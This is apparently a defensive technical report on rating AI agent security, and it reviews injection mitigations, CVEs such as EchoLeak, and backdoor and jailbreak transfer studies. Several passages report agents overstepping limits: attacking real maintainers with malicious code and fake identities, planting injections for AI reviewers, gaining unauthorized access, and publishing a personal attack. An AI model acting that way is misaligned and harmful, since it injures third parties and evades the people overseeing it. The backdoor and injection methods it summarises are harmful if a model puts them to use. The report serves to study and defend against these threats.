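Some restrictions limit the impact of an attack, while others only lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. CVSS gives credit for both. For the mail assistant that scored 7.1, these are the reductions an operator could claim:

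| Restriction | What it changes | Modified metric | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't send anything out | Impact | MVC:N | 5.3 |
| Hostile text can't add actions to the assistant's plan | Chance | MAT:P | 6.0 |
| The same, with rules that stop private mail reaching untrusted addresses | Impact | MVC:N | 5.3 |
| A filter looks for injected instructions | Chance | MAC:H | 6.0 |
| The owner approves each message | Chance | MUI:A | 7.0 |

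AIVSS has a single mitigation factor for all safeguards, so a well-tested filter could receive as much credit as removing a tool.

### Fewer permissions

The closest thing to a test of permissions alone comes from Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. Their system, TACIT, makes an agent write short programs instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. Secret files arrive in a wrapper. A program can process the contents, but the compiler rejects any program that tries to send them out or show them to the agent's model. The researchers ran the same tasks with and without the wrapper and counted the trials in which a secret appeared in the agent's output:

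| Model | Source of the attack | Leaks without the wrapper | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hidden instructions | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The user | 2 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Hidden instructions | 3 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | The user | 8 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The only large difference is for MiniMax when the user asked for the secrets. For hidden instructions, a gap of three leaks could easily be chance. The better reason to credit the wrapper is that the compiler applies the same rules whether or not the model has been hijacked.

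The restriction had little effect on performance. Agents using TACIT scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than ordinary tool-calling agents on a customer-service benchmark and less than two points lower on a coding benchmark. But the compiler can't check what an outside program does once the agent has started it, and a secret could still leak through the timing of the agent's actions. Restrictions also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools in a sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

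A permission limit can justify lowering a modified impact metric, such as MVC for stolen mail or MSI for false payments. To test the limit, the assessor should take the place of a hijacked model and use the agent's own credentials to try to email an unlisted address, hide text in a web link, or start another program that can do either. If any attempt succeeds, the limit has a loophole and the impact metric should not be lowered. The assessor doesn't need thousands of trials, because a rule in ordinary software normally produces the same result every time, but they need to repeat the test whenever someone adds a tool.

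### Separating untrusted data from decisions

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text control what the agent does. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. For example, a user might ask a mail assistant to send the latest contract to the address in Anna's email.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a plan as a short program: find Anna's email, extract the address, find the contract, send it.
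2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels the value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of these labels as the plan uses the value.
5. Before each tool call, a security policy written in code checks the call's arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

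If someone forges an email from Anna and hides an instruction in it to delete the mailbox, nothing gets deleted, because the plan has no such step. The forger could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. A policy that blocks addresses from untrusted emails would stop the contract from going to the wrong address, but it would also block Anna's real one.

This is why CaMeL's policies are expensive. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark for indirect injection. They compared it with Randori, their own agent, running each of 16 tasks three times without attacks and then adding attacks:

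| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
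| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

The attack totals for CaMeL include only the runs that finished. With the policies off, CaMeL still kept its two models separate, and about 99% of attacks failed. Turning the policies on stopped the rest but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for another design that plans first. Its data-flow rules reduced the attack success rate from at most 0.4% to zero, while task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

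Randori is the strongest successor to CaMeL in a direct comparison. Its rules are always on, but the planning model can approve the use of a particular piece of untrusted data before it has seen any. Both successful attacks on Randori were on a task in which the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker replaced the file's contents. Without these advance approvals, Randori blocked that attack too, but it completed only 30 tasks with Qwen3.7-plus and 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The comparison covers only 16 different tasks, so the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. *APPA* (2026) reports task completion of 64.2% to 91% and no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, but it used different tasks, so its results can't be directly compared with Randori's.

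None of these designs can detect false information in a document. An agent that pays invoices has to take the amount and the account from the invoice, and a rule based on where data came from would treat a forged invoice much the same as a real one. A false statement in an email can also end up in a summary. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Hostile content could not add actions to the plan, but it could mislead the agent about what was on the screen and so make it take a harmful branch already in the plan. Garby and colleagues found that the tracking can also fail, because CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string.

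With the separation alone, an attacker can steal mail only if the user's request already involves sending mail. The attacker doesn't control that condition, so the operator could set Modified Attack Requirements (MAT) to Present. Lowering MVC also requires policies that keep private mail from going to an address the attacker chose. If the payment agent takes its payment details from invoices, neither change would be justified for it.

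The assessor should replace the quarantined model's answers with hostile values and see which tool calls the interpreter still allows. They should also run the organisation's ordinary tasks with the policies on. If half of the tasks fail, staff will probably turn the policies off, and the score will no longer apply to the system they use.

### Filters for injected instructions

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scans incoming text for hidden instructions and checks actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in this mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the checks off. The checks had almost nothing left to stop, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the checks' effectiveness. The attacks had also been tuned to an older model,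 Claude Opus 4.7, and not to auto mode.

The same evaluation provides better evidence about the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. This is a useful improvement, but at 5.83% an attacker with ten independent attempts would still have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

Filters tend to protect less when the tests adapt to them. Odersky and colleagues cite evidence that attacks adapted to existing defences get past them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data.

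FIRST lets an operator set Modified Attack Complexity (MAC) to High when an intrusion prevention system has a validated signature for the flaw. A hidden instruction can take any wording, so no signature covers the whole weakness. Before setting MAC to High because of a filter, an assessor should require a test by people who know how the filter works, can revise their attacks, and have as many attempts as a real attacker would, which could be thousands for a public mailbox. If their attacks still get through reliably, MAC should stay at Low. Even a good filter shouldn't lower an impact metric, because an attack that gets past it does just as much damage.

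### Approval by a person

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure doesn't show whether people approve dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, the 13.6% mentioned earlier. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

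Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But developers' habits also suggest that they don't value the prompts much, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

People outside the software industry also approved many actions they hadn't asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, with no attacker involved. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time, or 32% excluding a phone call to an airport that most people were happy to allow. Another group set rules in advance but chose "ask me" for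 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Reviewers approve fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gives them better information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) tested requests that looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done earlier, such as sending an approved auditor a file built from data the user had said not to share. Reviewers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, 32.5% when they also had the user's original instructions and a full log, and 24.2% when the prompt explained what the action would lead to. With only 20 people in each group, the drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance. The better prompts also raised the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 33, which would be hard to sustain over hundreds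 of requests a day.

Reviewers may be less careful at work than they were in these studies. Half of the requests in the last study were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command each and caught the fewest. The studies differ in other ways too, but attacks on a real mailbox are rare, so its owner's situation is probably closer to that of Anthropic's testers. The owner may not notice an attack afterwards either. In an experiment reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

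If a reviewer refuses 13.6% of harmful requests, approval reduces the expected loss from each by only 13.6%. An attacker who gets two independent chances will have at least one request approved 98% of the time. Yet the operator of a mail assistant that handles messages as they arrive could cite such an approval step to set Modified User Interaction (MUI) to Active and claim the full reduction in severity score from 8.8 to 7.0. It would be more honest to leave MUI at None until the approval step has passed a test, and to record why.

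One of FIRST's examples for this metric is much stricter than a routine prompt. On a computer that restricts which programs can run, a user who wants to open a new one must give a reason, and an administrator decides whether to allow it. Asking less often may also help, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

The test should use the people who will review requests, with harmful requests planted late in their normal working sessions. Even if they refuse all 30 planted requests, their true approval rate for harmful requests could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The assessor should also check what happens after a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach.

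## Vulnerabilities and incidents in deployed products

In 2025 Microsoft disclosed two flaws that let attackers use text to take control of a Copilot assistant. One, known as EchoLeak, could make an office assistant leak a company's private data. The other could make a coding assistant run an attacker's code on a developer's computer. The model failed in a similar way in both cases, by following instructions hidden in text it was processing. The CVE records list the products but not the models inside them, so the two assistants may have used different models.

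### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. The security firm Aim Labs reported EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025, and Microsoft published it on 11 June. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as a variant of an attack already known from a dozen products. The model follows hidden instructions to look up private data and put it in the address of a link, which carries the data to the attacker's server. The flaw was serious because the assistant could read private data and send it out. The same model would have had little to leak in a chat window with no access to a mailbox.

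Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 under CVSS 3.1, according to the copy of the CVE record in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). The National Vulnerability Database's score, which appears in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, is 7.5. Both vectors describe an attack over a network that needs no account and no user interaction, and both rate the loss of confidentiality High. They differ on two metrics:

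| Metric | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | 1.1 points |
| Integrity | Low | None | 0.7 points |

In the older version, Scope recorded whether a flaw harms something outside the vulnerable component's own security authority. The disagreement is therefore the same as the one over the mail assistant's mailbox. If Copilot and the mailbox count as one system, because Copilot uses the employee's own access, Scope is unchanged.

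Both bodies chose None for user interaction, but that value is also debatable. In a social-media post reproduced by Intruder, the hostile email sits unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question. An assessor could count that question as interaction, which would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and the database's to 6.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats the 9.3 score and lists a CVSS 4.0 score as pending. With the impact values used earlier for the mail assistant, the CVSS 4.0 score would be 7.1 if the question counts as passive interaction and 8.8 if it doesn't.

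CISA also changed its rating of the technical impact. The change history in Genevois Informatique's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows that CISA's SSVC analysis of 11 June rated it partial, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the rating was total by 14 June. Partial is easier to defend if the rating measures how much of Copilot the attacker controls, and total is easier to defend if it measures how much of the employee's data the attacker can read.

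Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could apply the fix without customers installing anything. The CVE record does not identify what Microsoft changed. It could have trained the model to resist malicious emails, filtered them out before the model read them, or blocked the outgoing link. Training the model might also have protected other products that use it, while blocking the link would have protected only Copilot.

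### Code execution in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot helps programmers write and edit code. *CVE-2025-53773*, an analysis by the security company Wiz, traces a flaw in the assistant to its ability to change project files, including a settings file, without the user's approval. An attacker who hid instructions in source code could use that ability to run commands on the developer's computer. If the assistant could only suggest edits, the developer would have seen an odd suggestion instead.

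MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, the official CVE record, gives the flaw a score of 7.8 and rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability all as High. The flaw could therefore do more damage than EchoLeak, but Microsoft scored it 1.5 points lower because its attack vector is Local and it requires user interaction. If the two flaws swapped values for those two metrics, the coding flaw would score 9.8 and EchoLeak would score 7.1, or 5.5 using the National Vulnerability Database's impact ratings.

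The severity ranking depends mostly on how the hostile text reaches the model. The office Copilot collects the email itself, while a developer has to bring the hostile code onto the computer, which is a small obstacle if they download strangers' projects every day.

Microsoft fixed the flaw with a software update. GCVE lists Visual Studio 2022 versions from 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12 as affected. Updating the editor cannot retrain a model that runs on a server, so Microsoft must have changed the deployment, whether or not it also changed the model.

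### Milder flaws in the same two product families

Two other Microsoft records show how much scores can vary within a product family. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) covers CVE-2025-53787, another disclosure flaw in the office assistant. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) covers CVE-2025-62453, which let an attacker bypass a security feature because the coding assistant did not properly check AI-generated output.

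| | EchoLeak | Business Chat disclosure | GitHub Copilot code execution | GitHub Copilot security bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 vector: how the attack works | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:R |
| CVSS 3.1 vector: scope and harm | S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N | S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N | S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H | S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
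| Fix | On Microsoft's servers; model or deployment not stated | Official fix; model or deployment not stated | Editor update, so at least the deployment | Official fix; model or deployment not stated |

The two coding flaws differ in severity by 2.8 points. The milder one scores 0.5 points lower because the attacker needs an account. The other 2.3 points come from its smaller impact, since bypassing the security feature harms only integrity.

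The gap between the two office flaws is harder to interpret. The Business Chat vector is identical to the one the National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak, so the second flaw might look milder only because someone made a different choice about scope. STAR Labs' entry has no description of the flaw that could settle this, and its numbers are inconsistent. The vector lists integrity impact as None, but the breakdown beside it lists Low. The temporal score of 7.1, which accounts for the lack of a known exploit and the existence of a fix, fits a base score of 8.2, not 7.5. Someone might have revised the integrity value and updated only part of the entry.

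### Two cases from 2026 involving web access

The two 2026 cases described earlier involved Claude's access to the web, but they failed in different parts of the system. The forged mouse clicks in Claude for Chrome fooled the software around the model, so a better-trained model would have been no safer. Permission to act without asking made the flaw critical.

In the other case, the model did misbehave when a web page got Claude to leak a user's details by following links. But Anthropic fixed this by changing the deployment, which blocks leaks through that channel even if another page gets Claude to attempt one.

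### An incident with no attacker

Agents can also do harm without being instructed to. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent, built on the OpenClaw framework, that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. It could do this because it had permission to publish. A coding assistant that could only return text to its user might have written the same attack, but the user would have had to decide to post it.

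A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute was measuring how well models could solve a hacking challenge that required an agent to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

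In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in five of the other eight runs that went out of bounds, Mythos 5 anticipated that an AI system would review its code and tried to plant instructions for that system, a form of prompt injection.

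CVSS can't score any of this without a human attacker, and nobody had hijacked the model. The plan also didn't require a flaw in the open-source project, because it relied on persuading a person.

Several conditions turned the model's behaviour into actions against real people:

- UK AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools.
- It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous operations.
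- The instructions didn't forbid social engineering or attacks over the open internet.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions put the intended solution off limits.
- No monitor was watching the runs as they happened. General security monitoring noticed the data leaving, and the team stopped all the runs within an hour of that alert.

The faulty instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because UK AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

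UK AISI stresses that companies do not offer such models to the public under these conditions. That is true of the combination, but less so of the missing filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation for defensive security work, lacks the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. An invited customer who gave Mythos 5 open internet access would have recreated two of the conditions.

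### Separating the model's tendency from the conditions

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model's role by replaying the worst run at UK AISI without an internet connection. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated realistic results for its tool calls. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

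After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, and the same instruction might work better in a system prompt than in a summary. Even so, an assessor should not lower a severity score because a model gives the right answer when asked. The experiments on tool calls described earlier found a similar gap between models' answers and their actions.

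The replay is also relevant to u, the chance that nobody stops an action in time. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by writing that the maintainer was simulated, but its evidence didn't support this. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid justification that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might accept this justification and let the action through. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about its own monitor in an earlier incident.

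Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges in which the agent had already tried the permitted approach and failed. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model didn't try, they examined its reasoning to find the main explanation.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
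| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

An attack's success rate depends on the deployment as well as the model. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. If a deployment gave GPT-5.5 a working email account and an easy way to register on websites, its rate might rise. The same may be true of Opus 4.8, which also often ran out of context before it finished. These results are only indicative, because runs often involved a mixture of reasons and some were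 hard to interpret.

The models sometimes said that the scenario might not be real, which also complicates the ranking. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real ones. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but newer Claude models did so far more often. UK AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed. Deployments without any hint of a test could show which explanation is right, but a mistake there would hurt someone.

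Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. This rate reflects both the model's tendency to take such actions and the conditions of the test. The replay isolates the tendency somewhat better, and its results are worse for the model. None of the unsanctioned actions would have reached a real maintainer if the agents had been offline. UK AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, and is adding live monitoring. These changes to the deployment would also limit a badly behaved successor to Mythos 5.

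### The AIRQ review of 100 agents

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) rated 100 agents on their attack surface (how many ways an attacker can reach them), their blast radius (how much damage they could do) and their defences, and placed 11% in a category called "Fortified Leaders". Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported on AIRQ under a headline claiming that only 11% of agents survive a single hostile document, which AIRQ did not measure.

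Agents in that category have a large attack surface and strong defences to match. The other 89% are not all failures, because an agent with strong defences and a small attack surface would fall outside the category even though it might be safer. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* categorises agents by their attack surface and defences, not by their blast radius. A calendar reader and a payment agent could therefore share a category, even though a hijacked payment agent could do far more damage.

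Adversa AI, an AI agent security company, leads the review, which Tech Times calls independent. Contributors and reviewers come from organisations including OWASP, NIST and Cisco. Adversa AI has a commercial interest in the subject, though this doesn't make the ratings wrong. It describes the 100 products as the top agents, so they aren't a random sample and the 11% figure can't be generalised to all agents in use. The products span ten classes, and Adversa AI advises against ranking agents from different classes against each other.

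The ratings also depend on what vendors disclose. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* found that 83% of the defences vendors claim are not publicly verifiable, and it scores the claim and the proof separately. An agent can lose points because its vendor publishes little. Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls* adds that AIRQ doesn't score the extra protection in enterprise versions or self-hosted installations.

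AIRQ found that coding agents and agents that operate a computer had the largest attack surfaces and blast radii and the weakest defences. This is consistent with the earlier reasoning about permissions. But the finding describes how the products are built, and the review did not count attacks or losses.

### Why published cases cannot give a rate

A disclosed flaw can prove that a consequence is possible. EchoLeak showed that a hostile email can make an office assistant leak private data, and the UK AISI test showed that harm can occur without an attacker.

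It is hard to judge from published cases how much a permission matters, because people select these cases for being serious. Researchers look for flaws where the damage would be large, and the press reports the worst of what they find. Some mild cases get a CVE record, such as the leaked system prompt in the REMS chat assistant, but a chat window that runs the same model as a vulnerable agent and has never harmed anyone leaves no record. Suppose that 90 out of 100 published cases involved agents that could send data out. This would suggest that sending is dangerous if only 30% of all agents could do it, but not if 90% could. Published cases don't show what share of all agents can send data out.

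*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. The tests were meant to be offline but had an internet connection by mistake. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, including training runs and other evaluations, and found no others as serious.

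The incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The search's first stage selected 9.2 million of those transcripts for closer review because of signs such as public web addresses, which makes the rate one in 2.3 million. An earlier search found three of the four incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. The first and last rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, mainly because the larger collection includes so many runs in which the model had no opportunity to do this kind of harm. The last rate is more useful to an operator deciding whether to connect an agent to the internet, though it comes from tests and not from a product like the operator's own.

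## Measurements of how flaws pass from models and frameworks to products

When researchers find a flaw in one product, the makers of other products built on the same model need to know whether theirs have it too. These makers often change the model before using it. They may fine-tune it on their own data, or quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits so it runs on a cheaper machine. They may also merge it with another model by combining their weights, or distil it by training a second, usually smaller model to imitate it. Any of these changes could remove the flaw, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

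### Adversarial prompts

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on five ordinary datasets each, covering general instructions, coding and mathematics. They then simulated an attacker who can download the original model but can't query the fine-tuned versions while developing an attack. The attacker searches for text that makes the original answer a harmful request, then tries the same text on the fine-tuned versions. With a standard search method, 9% to 40% of prompts worked on both the original and fine-tuned versions, depending on the model.

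A second method raised this to between 63% and 89%. The attacker fine-tunes some copies of the original and records which prompts still work on them. A simple classifier learns to recognise those prompts from the original model's internal activity, and the search then favours prompts that the classifier expects to survive. Other ways of adapting or compressing the descendants made little difference:

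| Version of the descendant | Prompts that worked on it and on the original |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62–83% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter, a small set of added weights | 66–85% |
| Extra training on human preferences | 54–76% |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 62–86% |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 57–82% |

The descendant models still refused almost every harmful request that came without adversarial text, so a maker who tested only plain requests would have found nothing wrong.

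Makers can reduce the success of attacks developed on the original model if they keep their own weights private. Tan and colleagues secretly rearranged and rescaled the original model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its answers. For four models, this cut the success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. *Snare* (2026) reports that adversarial text from the base model failed every time on versions with an adapter, but those adapters appear to have been the paper's own defence. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the 66–85% success rate for ordinary adapters.

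These attacks come from the user. For a mail assistant, the more relevant test is prompt injection, which Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, measured on tasks from AgentDojo. They tuned injections on the small model Qwen3-4B, kept cases where the attack had worked there at least once, and tried them on other models:

| Model | Injections tuned to one task | Injections tuned to many tasks |
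|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The larger Qwen models belong to the same family as the small one but aren't fine-tuned from it, so this is evidence that related models have similar flaws, not that flaws pass through weights. Attacks can also transfer between unrelated models. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on almost every other model, though only 1–5% of the time on Claude Opus. Two products vulnerable to the same attack therefore may not share a base model.

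Distillation can also make models resemble each other. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks written for a student model transferred more often after distillation, even when the student was never trained on the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor's survival depends mostly on whether its author planned for the change. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors that made small models answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" whenever a trigger appeared. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the original task, which was judging whether a film review was positive, and afterwards on coding and mathematics. These are the shares of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's answer:

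| Backdoor | Model | At release | After clean examples | After coding and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Direct edit of the weights | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trigger chosen to persist | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

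For the last backdoor, Cui and colleagues chose a trigger that training on the ordinary task also tends to reinforce. The final round of fine-tuning included some film reviews, since mixing in examples of an old task is a common way to keep a model from forgetting it. Without the reviews, the backdoor's success rate in the Qwen model fell to 67%, but accuracy on reviews also fell, to 81%. A maker who tries to preserve a model's skills may therefore also preserve its backdoor.

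Distillation removes most ordinary backdoors. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models using clean instructions. The triggers had produced harmful answers 10% to 93% of the time in the teachers, but did so less than 6% of the time in the students. The triggers were rare words, so the training text gave the students almost no chance to learn what they did. De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from several common words that seldom appear together:

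| Teacher and student | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 98.4% | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 96.3% | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 98.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% |

The last two columns show that the trigger made no difference to the Mistral student, which had no working backdoor and answered a fifth of harmful requests with or without it. Much of the Qwen student's rate also came from a general loss of refusals. A separate test, in which the trigger made the model answer in French, gives clearer evidence that backdoors can pass through distillation. The students in that test answered in French 50–69% of the time with the trigger and at most 3.3% of the time without it.

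A change can also activate a backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an altered Llama-3.1-8B whose backdoor is meant to stay dormant until someone merges the model with another. Before any change, attacks on the model never succeeded. Brief fine-tuning raised the success rate only to 0.8%, but quantizing the model to 8 bits raised it to 91.7% with the trigger and 72.5% without. Most of that increase is again a general loss of refusals. A company that tested the model only before quantizing it would have missed both this loss and the backdoor.

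### Weakened refusals

Ordinary compression has less predictable effects. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts before compression and 34.8% after it. The compressed model also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so the drop didn't come from better judgement. When a test supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time before compression and 24.2% after. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

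Kaya also added random errors of the same size to the weights, and the effects of these errors averaged close to zero. The shifts therefore came from the particular way the 4-bit format rounded each weight. Another 4-bit format changed neither Llama nor Qwen2.5. Even 8-bit copies, whose overall rates hardly changed, got a different verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. A maker therefore learns almost nothing by trying one harmful request before and after compression.

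People can also remove refusals on purpose. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) applied two such methods to six models. The methods cut refusal rates by 62% and 74% in instruction-tuned models, and by 45% and 29% in reasoning models, which had refused less to begin with. A maker who downloads a modified model from a stranger can't assume it refuses what the original refused.

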